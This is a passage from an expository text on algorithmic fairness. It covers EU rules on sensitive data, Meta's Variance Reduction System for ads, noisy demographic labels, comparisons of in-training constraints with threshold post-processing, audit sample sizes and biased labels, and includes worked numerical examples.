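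European equality law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, but data protection law may stop a developer earlier, because it restricts the use of sensitive data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. Article 10(5) of the AI Act makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems, who may process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include most credit scoring of individuals and many hiring tools. Providers must show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, wouldn't be adequate. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them from other parties and delete them once the bias is corrected.

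These conditions suit a developer who uses labels to train or check a model. They are hard to reconcile with separate thresholds, because the lender would need every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as it used the model. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, so developers should check the current text before relying on these conditions.

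### How Meta adjusted its ad delivery

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, alleging that the algorithms deciding which Facebook users saw housing ads discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. The parties settled within days. According to the Justice Department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a $115,054 penalty, the most the law then allowed, and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

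Meta's engineers describe the system in a paper by Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*. Whenever Facebook has room for an ad, the candidates compete in an auction on their total bids:

total bid = advertiser's bid × multiplier + quality score

The system changes only the multiplier in the ranking, so Timmaraju and colleagues class it as post-processing. If women have had too few of an ad's impressions (the times it appears on a screen), the system tries to raise the multiplier for women and lower it for men, without looking up anyone's sex or race. A small neural network takes a numerical summary of the user's activity and a list of the groups the ad has under-served so far, and predicts whether a higher bid would help. One network handles gender and another race, and the system raises the bid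 only if both predict that this would help.

Meta needs group information to measure the gap. For gender, it uses what users report. For race, it uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census figures for a person's surname and zip code into a probability for each racial group. Meta processes people in batches and adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy.

The gap is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of the ad's impressions and its share of the eligible audience. The eligible audience is the users who fit the advertiser's targeting, weighted by how many ads they see. Suppose it is 20% Black, 20% Hispanic, 50% white and 10% other, and the ad's impressions divide 12%, 18%, 58% and 12%. The differences are 8, 2, 8 and 2 points, so the gap is 10%, and Meta would have to move a tenth of the impressions to close it. A gap of zero is demographic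 parity within the eligible audience.

Meta and the department agreed on targets in January 2023. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, the gap by gender had to be at most 10% for 91.7% of ads, and the gap by estimated race had to be at most 10% for 81%. In a two-week live test, the system reduced the share of ads above the 10% limit by 76% for gender and 54% for race. Meta reported in a July 2023 addition to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that the outside reviewer had found the standards met. Meta pays the reviewer and supplies the totals it works from.

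Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system independently in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They bought 36 pairs of identical ads for products such as golf and insurance, and labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch the system on. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the gap was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The test was somewhat generous to Meta because Imana and colleagues couldn't see the eligible audience. They estimated it from the average audience of the adjusted ads, and each adjusted ad's audience was bound to be fairly close to that average.

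With the improvement, Meta's advertisers reached 9.8% fewer people on average and paid 12% more for every thousand people reached. For a hair-product ad, the system levelled down in four of six comparisons, reaching fewer people in both groups. Imana and colleagues also tried dividing an ad's budget as an alternative, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost.

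The targets had weaknesses. They count impressions, not people, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would pass as perfectly balanced. They also count every ad equally, however many impressions it gets. Using a sample of political ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that if Meta exempted the largest 19% of ads, as the race target allows, 79% of all impressions would go unadjusted. They had no evidence that Meta does this.

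Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where it has no binding targets to meet, and the effect there was much weaker. The audience for the hair-product ad was 60–65% Black without the system, 55–60% Black when the ad was labelled as a job or credit ad, and 43–44% Black when it was labelled as a housing ad.

Court oversight was to last until June 27, 2026, and the department's list of reviewer's reports stops at December 2024. It is unclear whether the system still runs as it did under the settlement.

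### When labels are private

Meta adds noise to totals, but people can also add noise to their own answers, so that nobody else has a record of their true group. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2020) shows how to correct a predictor with these noisy labels and why the ordinary correction fails.

Suppose each applicant privately draws a random number and reports the true group with a probability of 75% and the other group otherwise. Groups A and B contain equally many people who would repay, and a classifier approves 80% of them in A and 60% in B. The lender sees only the reported groups, each of which is a mixture:

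reported A: 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 60% = 75%

reported B: 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 60% = 65%

The measured gap is 10 points, half the true gap. Because the lender knows the mixing probabilities, it can solve the two equations to recover the true rates of 80% and 60%. If the groups differ in size, it must first estimate the true number of repayers in each, which it can do in the same way.

Suppose the lender skips this step and equalises the rates it sees by withdrawing 13% of approvals from people reported as A. Both reported groups then have an approval rate of 65%. But the true rates are 72% in A and 58% in B, so there is still a 14-point gap that doesn't appear in the lender's figures.

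Mozannar and colleagues instead put the true rates into the linear program and allow for the chance that each person's label is wrong. If the lender can still only withdraw approvals, it has to withdraw 44% of approvals in reported A, which brings both true rates to 53%. With accurate labels, it could have equalized them at 60%. Even repayers in B now do worse than before, because a quarter of them are labelled A and some of those lose their loans.

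Mozannar and colleagues prove that if a model ignores the reported group and its error rates are exactly equal across the reported groups, they are also exactly equal across the true groups. If the rates are only approximately equal, the noise makes the remaining gap look smaller than it is. Mozannar and colleagues therefore adapt the two-step method of Woodworth and colleagues, using the reported labels in training and the corrected linear program afterwards.

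On the Adult census data, this gave a smaller gap between men and women than constrained training alone at every level of privacy, but lower accuracy. Stronger privacy also takes far more data. If people reported their true group only 52.5% of the time instead of 75%, guaranteeing the same gap in the worst case would take about 2,400 times as many cases.

### When labels are missing or estimated

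Often some people state their group and others leave the question blank. Mozannar and colleagues suggest training on everyone but measuring the gap between groups only on those who answered. The accuracy guarantee then depends on the total number of people, while the fairness guarantee depends on the number who stated their group.

This works if the people who answer are typical of their group. For equalized odds, the chance of answering can differ by group and outcome, but among people with the same group and outcome it must not depend on anything that affects the decision. If applicants in B with strong files are more willing to answer, the lender will overestimate B's true positive rate and may miss a real gap.

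A developer without group labels can estimate groups from other facts, as Meta does with surnames and zip codes. Error rates based on these estimates can be misleading, even when the estimates use everything in each person's file. For example, a lender might have 100 applicants with identical files, 50 in group A and 50 in group B. Of these, 40 in A and 20 in B repay. Based on the files, each applicant is equally likely to be in either group, so the lender would estimate 30 repayers in each.

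Mozannar and colleagues fix this by estimating the group from the file and the outcome together. Each repayer in the example then counts as two-thirds of a person in A and one-third in B, which restores the totals of 40 and 20. But to learn those fractions, the lender needs some people whose group and repayment it knows, so it still has to collect some group labels.

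## Comparing the two routes on real data

A developer who has group labels and can retrain the model can use either route, and will want the one that predicts more accurately at the same level of fairness. An experiment with 11,000 models found that training under the constraint gave no better trade-off than constraining the model afterwards, although training is the usual recommendation. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), for example, recommends it on the grounds that a model optimising accuracy and fairness together typically reaches the best trade-off between them. The experiment's results also suggest why earlier comparisons may have favoured training.

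### Two errors in earlier comparisons

One error is to compare methods that start from different models. Suppose a researcher uses gradient boosting, which builds a score from many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. She trains it under equalized odds and gets an accuracy of 80% with a gap of five percentage points between groups. She then adjusts the thresholds of an ordinary logistic regression until it has the same gap, and gets 77%. The three-point difference may come from the choice of model rather than from constrained training, because boosted trees often predict better than logistic regression. If she had adjusted the thresholds of ordinary boosted trees, she might have got 80% too.

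The other error is to allow the methods different amounts of slack. Training methods usually leave some gap between groups, while researchers usually apply the correction of Hardt and colleagues in its exact form, which removes the gap. In the two-triangle example, exact correction lowered group A's accuracy to 0.65, but correction with a slack of 0.1 left it at 0.75. A training method that left a gap of 0.1 and gave A an accuracy of 0.72 would be more accurate for A than the exact correction, but less accurate than the correction with equal slack.

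*A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) added known biases to a dataset and measured how closely each model agreed with the best possible classifier. When the bias affected how the features were measured, the model trained under the constraint stayed close to that classifier, while the post-processed model agreed with it less in one group as the bias grew. The paper explains that constrained training allowed a small fairness gap in return for accuracy, which the post-processing method could not do.

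### Making the models comparable

Cruz and Hardt handle slack with their linear program for approximate equalized odds. To handle different underlying models, they introduce unprocessing, which takes a model trained under a constraint and chooses the most accurate threshold for each group without any constraint.

For example, constrained training might raise the scores in group B so that people with a 40% chance of repaying score 55%. With a threshold of 50%, the model approves them, although most will default. Unprocessing moves B's threshold above 55%, so accuracy rises and the gap between the groups returns. Researchers unprocess a model only to measure how accurate its scores are without the constraint, so that they can compare it with other models.

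Unprocessing hardly changes an ordinary model because the model's scores are roughly calibrated in each group, so the same threshold is best for every group.

A researcher can repeat the whole comparison as follows.

1. Split the data at random into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.
2. Train many models with each method, including ordinary training, and draw the settings for each model at random.
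3. Unprocess every model on the validation data and record its accuracy.
4. Pick the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy, ignoring fairness.
5. Still on the validation data, use the linear program to find that model's best group thresholds for each slack, from zero up to its own unconstrained gap in steps of 0.01.
6. On the test data, measure the accuracy and the gap of every original model and of each adjusted version of the chosen one. Estimate the uncertainty by recomputing the results on random resamples of the test data.
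7. Compare models only at the same gap. If constrained training has an advantage, some of its models will be more accurate than the chosen model with adjusted thresholds.

### Results from 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt used five prediction tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey, a US census survey, and tested equalized odds between four racial groups (white, Black, Asian and other). Their sixth dataset, the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), has about 49,000 records and three racial groups. The task there was to predict who would use a lot of medical care.

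Cruz and Hardt began with four ordinary kinds of model: gradient boosting, random forests (which average many decision trees), neural networks and logistic regression. They paired these with five fairness methods wherever the software allowed it. Two of the methods change the data before training. The other three impose the constraint during training: exponentiated gradient, the reweighting procedure of Agarwal and colleagues; grid search, a simpler version that tries a grid of multipliers; and FairGBM, a form of gradient boosting with the constraint built in. Together with the four ordinary models, this made 20 combinations. They trained each combination 50 times per dataset with different settings, which made 1,000 models per dataset. They repeated the census tasks with only white and Black people, which brought the total to 11,000.

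On every dataset, adjusting the thresholds of the single most accurate model matched or beat every other model at every gap size, within 95% confidence intervals. The theorem on Bayes-optimal scores predicts this result when scores are close to the true probabilities, and Cruz and Hardt think gradient boosting probably produces such scores on tabular data like this. They found no real case resembling the counterexamples of Woodworth and colleagues.

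| Census task | People in the data | How Cruz and Hardt trained the most accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.6 million | Ordinary gradient boosting |
| Public health insurance | 1.1 million | Ordinary gradient boosting |
| Commuting time | 1.4 million | Gradient boosting, after removing correlations with race from the features |
| Change of address | 0.6 million | Gradient boosting under a constraint, by grid search |
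| Employment | 2.3 million | Gradient boosting, after removing correlations with race from the features |

On three of the five tasks in the table, the most accurate model came from a fairness method. The experiment therefore supports adjusting the thresholds of the best available score, but not the stronger claim that ordinary training always produces that score. Cruz and Hardt say that a fairness method can do best here only by finding more accurate scores, and suggest that extra computation may be one reason. The number of attempts may be another, since each dataset had 250 gradient-boosting models trained with a fairness method and only 50 without. If the two kinds were equally good, the most accurate model would usually come from the larger set.

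Exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting, and on some datasets both it and grid search took up to a hundred times as long. FairGBM added relatively little training time. Solving the linear program usually took a few seconds. The trained models varied widely in how closely they met the constraint, whereas a developer who adjusts thresholds can aim for a particular gap.

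The runs with two groups are a weaker test. On the income task, the most accurate model's gap was 0.38 with four groups but only 0.16 with two. On the address and employment tasks, it was below 0.01 with two groups, so there was almost nothing for a fairness method to fix. The MEPS result agreed with the others, but its confidence intervals were wide. Cruz and Hardt also warn that scores learned from a smaller dataset may be further from the true probabilities, in which case correcting them could fail.

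The winning rule uses each person's race, so the experiment doesn't show which option is best for a lender that may not do this.

### Other benchmarks

In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh, Gohar and colleagues (2025) compared seven training methods on seven tabular datasets. An earlier benchmark, which used a single group of settings, had ranked one of these methods first. When Ganesh and colleagues varied the learning rate, mini-batch size and network shape, other methods did as well or better. With large batches and a high learning rate, most of the methods that had done well under other settings failed to converge, while adversarial training, which had been unremarkable under those settings, gave good fairness scores. After tuning, several methods were competitive on almost every dataset.

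They didn't test post-processing, so their results can't show which route is better. But the results do give reason to distrust any comparison that tries only one setting per method, which makes the 50 settings per combination in Cruz and Hardt's experiment more valuable. They also show that constrained training needn't be slow, since the slowest of the seven methods took at most about 60% longer than ordinary training.

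*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compared ten methods, including Cruz and Hardt's thresholds, and found that which methods did best depended on the measure used. On a census task about public health insurance, an unconstrained model was 78.8% accurate. Under one of the tighter limits on demographic parity, the threshold method was 78.3% accurate, compared with 72.3% for exponentiated gradient. But the threshold method's outputs were much worse at ranking people than those of most of the training methods, scoring about 69% on a measure where the unconstrained model scored 81%.

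This is mostly because the threshold method outputs only yes-or-no decisions, so it can't rank one approved person above another. That doesn't matter to a lender that needs only a decision. But separate thresholds leave the score as unequal as before, so if a loan officer will see the score and weigh it against other factors, a method that constrains the score may suit the lender better.

Defrance and colleagues also used a dataset of 856 school pupils with two sets of labels: people's guesses about who would succeed, which the researchers expected to be biased, and what actually happened. They trained models on the guesses. Fairer models were less accurate when tested against the guesses, as usual, but more accurate when tested against the real outcomes. The methods with the better trade-off on the guesses did worse on the real outcomes. The dataset is small, but the result is a serious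 problem for every benchmark that treats its labels as the truth. Correcting a score works well when the score accurately predicts the right thing, and accuracy on biased labels doesn't show that it does.

The closest recent parallel to Cruz and Hardt's experiment is Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, which tested models trained on private synthetic data. These are artificial records that imitate a real dataset, with enough random noise that no single person's record can affect them much. Angelozzi and Arcolezi used four datasets, three kinds of model, 12 levels of privacy and 20 random repetitions. They scored each result by its distance from a perfect model:

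score = √(½ × (1 − accuracy)² + ½ × gap²)

A lower score is better. They also used a version of the score with a different accuracy measure, and calculated the gap in either approval rates or true positive rates. The best post-processing method scored lower than the best training method in 79.2% of 11,088 paired comparisons, and lower than the best pre-processing method in 72.8%.

On average, post-processing scored 0.029 better than the training methods. For a model with 80% accuracy and a gap of 0.10, a score worse by that amount would mean a gap of about 0.17 at the same accuracy. The training methods kept accuracy close to an unconstrained model's but closed less of the gap, so a developer who gives accuracy more weight than this formula does might rank them higher. The formula also compares models with different gaps, unlike Cruz and Hardt's procedure.

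Angelozzi and Arcolezi checked two other ways the comparison might have been unfair. Post-processing had used real held-out records to set its adjustments, so they repeated the test with private records. They also tuned the training methods further. Neither change altered the overall result. They suggest that post-processing does well because it works with whatever signal remains in the predictions, while a training method has to learn the fairness correction from noisy records.

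Public agencies often have a fixed number of places and select the people with the highest scores. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) tested four such policy settings. Constrained training reduced disparities only slightly in three settings and made them appreciably worse in the fourth. According to the paper, these methods are generally built for a threshold near 50%, which can be far from the point where an agency runs out of places. Some also output only a yes or no, so an agency with more yeses than places would have to choose among those people at random.

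Combining the routes doesn't necessarily help. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues studied outcomes with more than two categories. They trained models under a constraint until the gap fell below a set level, then corrected the outputs. The results generally fell between those of each method alone. The two-step procedure of Woodworth and colleagues might suggest a better result, but it was designed to guarantee a small gap on new people, not to improve the trade-off.

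Almost all of this evidence comes from tables with a modest number of columns. Cruz and Hardt leave images and text to future work, and the results could differ there. Their explanation depends on scores close to the true probabilities, and a large network that fits its training images perfectly may give very overconfident scores. An image or a paragraph also contains far more information than a census record, so a model can more easily discard something that a fair predictor would need.

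### When adjusting thresholds widens the gap

A correction that equalises rates on one sample can leave them unequal on another. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested how often this happens with ThresholdOptimizer, a tool in the open-source package Fairlearn that sets separate thresholds for each group. The study covered eight evaluations in areas such as criminal justice, lending and education, with two or three kinds of model in each, for a total of 21 cases. The main results concern demographic parity:

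| Gap before the correction | Cases | Gap narrowed | Gap widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.2 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Between 0.05 and 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Below 0.05 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Four of the five failures in the top row came from very small groups. Narla measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates, regardless of group size. The COMPAS test data had seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. For two of the three COMPAS models, the gap after correction was 0.714, or five-sevenths, a value consistent with a group of seven. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, which removed only eight of the 1,235 defendants, the gap narrowed for all three models, falling from 0.385 to 0.187 for logistic regression. The same check reversed the two failures on census data.

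The fifth failure was a random forest that predicted pupils' results in mathematics. Its gap grew from 0.235 to 0.363. The forest had fitted its training records perfectly, and Narla had set the thresholds on those same records, where the scores looked far more reliable than they would be for new pupils. With thresholds set on held-out records, the gap fell to 0.007. The data covered only 395 pupils, so the exact figures mean little, but the cause of the failure isn't specific to this dataset. A developer should set thresholds on people who aren't in the training data, as Cruz and Hardt did, although this leaves less data for training. For logistic regression and gradient boosting, which don't fit their training records so closely, held-out thresholds improved the gap by less in all four cases that Narla tried.

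Three of the four cases in the bottom row failed, but the increases were small. The largest was from 0.009 to 0.031 in farm lending, and all three gaps stayed below 0.05. A gap near zero has little room to shrink, so random variation alone would produce many such increases. Narla sensibly recommends measuring the original gap before deciding whether to correct it, but four cases are too few to support 0.05 as a cut-off. The top row also contains less independent evidence than its total of 14 cases implies, because five of them use the same law school data. Counting those data once leaves six successes out of 11 or seven out of 12, depending on which version Narla keeps.

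Adjusting thresholds can also do harm that the gap doesn't measure. In the consumer lending data, gradient boosting originally predicted default for under 4% of borrowers, and predicted it 2.8 times as often in the lowest income quartile as in the highest. After the correction, the two quartiles had almost the same rate, but the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every quartile, twice the share who actually defaulted.

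The study's accuracy losses, which reached 16 percentage points, combine the effect of the constraint with the effect of a new objective. Narla had set ThresholdOptimizer to maximise balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for people who default with the accuracy for people who don't, while the original model used an ordinary threshold of 50%. Narla acknowledges this and says that separating the two effects would require an unconstrained model tuned for balanced accuracy. Unprocessing with that objective would produce such a model.

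### How many people an audit needs

A minimum of 30 people per group removes the most absurd results, but it doesn't make the remaining measurements precise. Woodworth and colleagues give a number that is always enough. Their test measures the gaps in true and false positive rates between two groups on a random sample, and reports a violation if either is larger than half the gap that the auditor wants to detect. Let α be that gap, δ the permitted chance of a wrong verdict, and P the share of the population in the rarest combination of group and outcome. The sample is large enough if

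n > 16 × ln(32/δ) / (α² × P)

With at least this many people, the test has a probability above 1 − δ of passing a predictor that has no gap, and a probability above 1 − δ of flagging one whose gap is α or more. This guarantee does not cover gaps between zero and α.

Suppose that an auditor wants to detect a gap of 0.1 with 95% confidence, and that group B's repayers are the rarest combination, at 5% of applicants. Then ln(32/0.05) is about 6.46, and the formula gives

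16 × 6.46 / (0.01 × 0.05) ≈ 207,000 people

Detecting a gap of 0.05 would take four times as many people, or about 827,000. If the rarest combination were 1% of applicants instead of 5%, detecting a gap of 0.1 would take about a million people.

These figures are sufficient, but an auditor can usually manage with fewer people because the formula is cautious enough to cover every possible predictor. Comparing a single rate near 50% between two groups takes about 770 people in each group, according to a standard approximation. If each group makes up 5% of applicants, the auditor needs a sample of about 15,000. Checking both error rates, or more than two groups, requires a larger sample.

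Even the smaller figure is larger than many of the datasets that researchers use. In a test set of 1,235 people, like the one for COMPAS, a combination of group and outcome that makes up 5% of the total has about 62 members. A rate near 50% measured on 62 people has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, which is larger than the gap the auditor is looking for. The sample must also exclude anyone whose data was used to train the model or set the thresholds, so someone who uses most of their 20,000 labelled records for training may not have enough left to show that the result is fair.

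### Who gets a different decision

Two models can have the same accuracy and the same gap between groups but make different decisions about the same person. Setting a separate threshold for each group, without randomising, changes the decision only for people whose scores lie between the old threshold and their group's new one. Constrained training changes the scores themselves, so it can change the decision for anyone, including people whose scores were far from the threshold.

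Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, measured the difference on five datasets. They trained an ordinary neural network, applied several fairness methods, and tuned these where possible to reach similar accuracy and fairness. For each method, they then listed the people for whom it had changed the decision. Of the people who appeared on at least one list, less than 9% appeared on all of them.

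That overlap figure is hard to interpret on its own because the methods also changed decisions for very different numbers of people. On a credit dataset, one post-processing method changed 0.4% of decisions and exponentiated gradient changed 18.4%, so the overlap couldn't have been much above 2% even if everyone affected by the first method was also affected by the second. On the Adult census data, the numbers were closer and would have allowed an overlap of up to about 45%, so the low figure there reflects a real difference in whose decisions the methods changed.

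Krco and colleagues also ran each method ten times. These are the results on the Adult data for methods aimed at demographic parity:

| Method | Route | Decisions changed, on average | Decisions changed in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds | Post-processing | 8.6% | 8.5% |
| Reject option classification | Post-processing | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Adversarial training | Training | 11.6% | 4.2% |
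| Exponentiated gradient | Training | 18.9% | 0.1% |

Reject option classification reverses decisions near the threshold, in favour of the disadvantaged group and against the other. Like separate thresholds, it affected almost the same people in every run. Exponentiated gradient changed nearly a fifth of all decisions in each run, but hardly anyone was affected in all ten. This may be partly because it picks at random from a collection of classifiers. More than 37% of its changes also worked against demographic parity, giving a yes to a man or a no to a woman.

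The pattern has exceptions. On a Dutch census dataset, reject option classification changed 48% of decisions, more than any other method. On COMPAS, exponentiated gradient was very consistent between runs. But Ganesh and colleagues found similar instability in other training methods. They looked at sets of models with similar accuracy on the Adult data and counted the people whose prediction depended on which model the developer picked. This was 17% of people with ordinary training and between 28% and 47% with the seven constrained methods.

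When a lender replaces a model already in use, these differences matter to customers as well as auditors. Someone whose approval becomes a refusal will want a reason. With separate thresholds, the lender can point to the applicant's score and the threshold for their group, although the applicant may well object to a threshold that depends on group. With a retrained model, the lender may have to say that another training run would have approved the loan. Krco and colleagues recommend that developers compare the old and new decisions before switching, and check how many people are affected, who they are, whether they gain or lose, and whether the gap persists in smaller subgroups.

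## Why accuracy falls, and when training damages what the model learns

A fairness constraint can lower accuracy in two ways. First, it rules out some sets of decisions, perhaps including the most accurate one. The accuracy lost this way is the same whether the developer imposes the constraint during training or afterwards. Second, constrained training can produce scores that separate good cases from bad ones less well than an ordinary model's. If a model's accuracy drops from 80% to 76%, the developer needs to know how much of the drop comes from each cause, because switching methods can recover only the second kind of loss.

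### The floor under demographic parity

Suppose that 60% of group A and 30% of group B would repay, and that a lender must approve the same share, q, of both groups. If q is 45%, at least 15% of the people in A would have repaid but don't get a loan, however good the model is. A group's error rate is always at least the difference between its base rate and the share of it that the lender approves, so

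error in A + error in B ≥ |0.6 − q| + |0.3 − q| ≥ 0.3

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that for any predictor that satisfies demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the gap in base rates. At least one group must therefore have an error rate of half the gap or more, which is 0.15 here. Allowing approval rates to differ lowers the minimum sum by the size of the allowed difference, so a difference of 0.1 lowers it from 0.3 to 0.2.

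The choice of q determines which group bears the errors. A lender with perfect foresight could approve 60% of each group, with no errors in A and a 30% error rate in B. If B made up a tenth of applicants, overall accuracy would still be 97%.

The bound sets a minimum for the total error, not for the drop in accuracy. The lender with the three-value score has base rates of 75% and 60%, so its floor is 0.15. With its 80% threshold, it already misjudges 27% of A and 36% of B, a total of 0.63. The bound therefore doesn't show that demographic parity would reduce this lender's accuracy. It matters most for very accurate models, because their total error is more likely to start below the floor.

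### Why equalized odds has no such floor

A perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds whatever the base rates are, so better data can in principle eliminate the accuracy lost to this constraint. Until then, the constraint lowers accuracy because one group is harder to predict than the other, as in the two-triangle example.

Chai, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, estimated how much accuracy a given type of network must lose to meet each fairness criterion. The best achievable accuracy fell noticeably as they tightened the constraint for demographic parity, but hardly fell for equalized odds. They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and equalized odds isn't inherent.

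This is true in principle, but their flat curve is weaker evidence for it than it looks. They calculate the highest accuracy mathematically compatible with the constraint, assuming only that accuracy, overall and in each group, can't exceed what ordinary training achieves. For example, suppose a network predicts high incomes with 80.5% accuracy for men and 92% for women, when 31% of the men and 11.3% of the women have high incomes. If both groups had a true positive rate of 40% and a false positive rate of 1.4%, equalized odds would hold and both accuracies would stay the same. The calculation doesn't establish whether any network could produce those rates.

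The methods that Chai and colleagues actually ran did lose accuracy. Theirs retrains only the last layer of the network, with a separate constant for each group. It gave these results, averaged over three runs, where the gap is the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates:

| Data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 65.6% | 63.9% | 38.9% | 1.0% |
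| Adult | 85.2% | 83.5% | 20.7% | 3.1% |
| CelebA (photographs of faces) | 82.7% | 81.5% | 26.4% | 3.0% |

A loss of one or two points of accuracy is small for such a large reduction in the gap. Hardt and colleagues' correction lowered accuracy by about three points on each dataset and left gaps of 10% to 12% on the test data.

Requiring both criteria at once reduces accuracy far more than requiring only one. When base rates differ, a rule can satisfy both only if it approves defaulters at the same rate as repayers. Chai and colleagues point out that such a rule can be no more accurate than giving everyone the same answer.

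### When the recorded outcomes are biased

All these losses are calculated on the assumption that the data record the right outcomes. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested what happens when they don't. They simulated the bias, because real datasets rarely come with a second, unbiased set of labels. Some of their data were wholly artificial. For the rest, they used COMPAS, treated its records of reoffending as the truth, and then corrupted the labels to disadvantage one group. They trained classifiers on the corrupted labels, with and without demographic parity.

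The fairer classifiers did worse when scored against the corrupted labels, which is the usual finding, but better when scored against the true labels. Their advantage on the true labels grew as the corrupted labels became more biased. The school data of Defrance and colleagues, described in the previous section, show the same reversal with real biased labels.

The result depends on the groups actually being alike. Wick and colleagues built the artificial data that way and sampled COMPAS so that both groups reoffended equally often. When they kept the real difference between the groups, demographic parity reduced accuracy even against the true labels when label bias was small, and improved it only when the bias was large.

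*Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019) proves more generally that, for any biased dataset, there is some ideal population in which one classifier is both as fair and as accurate as possible, even though the same classifier shows a trade-off on the data. But the lender may not serve that population. Someone who says that a fairness constraint doesn't reduce accuracy has to give a reason to think the records are wrong in the direction that the constraint corrects.

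### A case where the constraint finds the right rule

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) prove that, under certain conditions, the constraint repairs the damage. For example, an employer might have records of 1,200 past workers from group A and 400 from group B. Half of each group had strong applications, and 75% of those workers were good at the job, compared with 25% of the rest. The best rule is therefore to hire people with strong applications. But managers recorded 40% of the good workers in B as bad.

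| | Workers | Truly good | Recorded as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, strong application | 600 | 450 | 450 |
| A, weak application | 600 | 150 | 150 |
| B, strong application | 200 | 150 | 90 |
| B, weak application | 200 | 50 | 30 |

In the records, 110 of the 200 people in B with strong applications were bad workers. Ordinary training therefore produces a model that hires the strong applicants in A and nobody in B.

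Now suppose the employer requires equal opportunity, measured on the same faulty records. The best rule satisfies this requirement because it selects 450 of the 600 people in A recorded as good and 90 of the 120 in B, which is 75% in each case. The managers' mistakes did not depend on the strength of the application, so they removed the same share of good workers from both rows of B. A model that hired nobody in B would have to hire nobody in A either, and would make 720 errors on the records instead of 440. The constrained learner therefore chooses the best rule.

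| | Accuracy on the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.8% | 68.8% |
| With equal opportunity | 72.5% | 75.0% |

An employer with only the records would conclude that fairness had cost it 1.3 percentage points, when it had gained more than six.

The constraint produces this gain even when it is applied only after training. An ordinary model trained on these records would score people in B at 45% if they had strong applications and 15% if they didn't. The ranking is still right, so a threshold between those two scores restores the best rule. The scores remain wrong, since the people at 45% have a 75% chance of being good workers, and an employer who reads the scores as probabilities would still underrate everyone in B. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* similarly notes, in its case study of Blum and Stangl's work, that two classifiers can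 make the same optimal decisions from different probabilities.

Blum and Stangl assume that the best rule selects the same share of each group and is equally accurate in both, so true base rates are equal. They also assume that group A's records are correct, that the mistakes in B are random among the good workers, that the data are unlimited, and that the learner finds the exact optimum. Group A must also be large enough for the rule's errors on it to matter. If the two groups were the same size and managers had mislabelled 80% of the good workers in B, the constrained rule with the fewest recorded errors would hire nobody.

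The choice of criterion also matters, because the best rule in this example violates equalized odds. Among people recorded as bad, the rule selects 25% in A but 39% in B, since many of those in B are good workers. Demographic parity works here, although Blum and Stangl say that it also fails when labels are biased. Mislabelling doesn't remove anyone from the data, so the best rule still hires half of each group, and no other rule with equal hiring rates makes fewer recorded errors. This agrees with Wick and colleagues' simulations.

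### Missing people and shifted data

Demographic parity fails when people are missing from the data. Suppose half of each group is qualified and a perfect test can identify them, but half of the qualified people in B never entered the records. Of B's original 400 people, 300 remain, and 100 are qualified. The best rule now selects 50% of A and 33% of B. To make the rates equal without turning away anyone qualified, the model has to select 50 unqualified people in B as well. Equal opportunity doesn't have this problem here, because the best rule still selects every qualified person in both groups.

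*How to be fair?* (2024) gives the general reason. A gap in approval rates depends on who is in the data and what the model decides about them, so a skewed selection of people affects the measurement but wrong labels don't.

Wick and colleagues kept label bias at 20% and removed more and more of the protected group's positive cases from the training data. Ordinary training became increasingly unfair to that group. Training under the constraint became unfair to the other group, because it corrected for a difference that existed only in the training data. Accuracy fell in both cases. When they instead applied the fairness penalty to a separate set of people without outcome labels, selection rates stayed nearly equal throughout. This works only if the second set represents the population, but unlabeled data are often much easier to get than outcomes.

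Results conflict for reweighing, which changes the weights of training cases so that group and outcome are no longer related. Wick and colleagues found that it overcorrected for people missing from the data, just as constrained training did. *How to be fair?* re-examined their experiment and concluded that reweighing deals with selection bias but not label bias.

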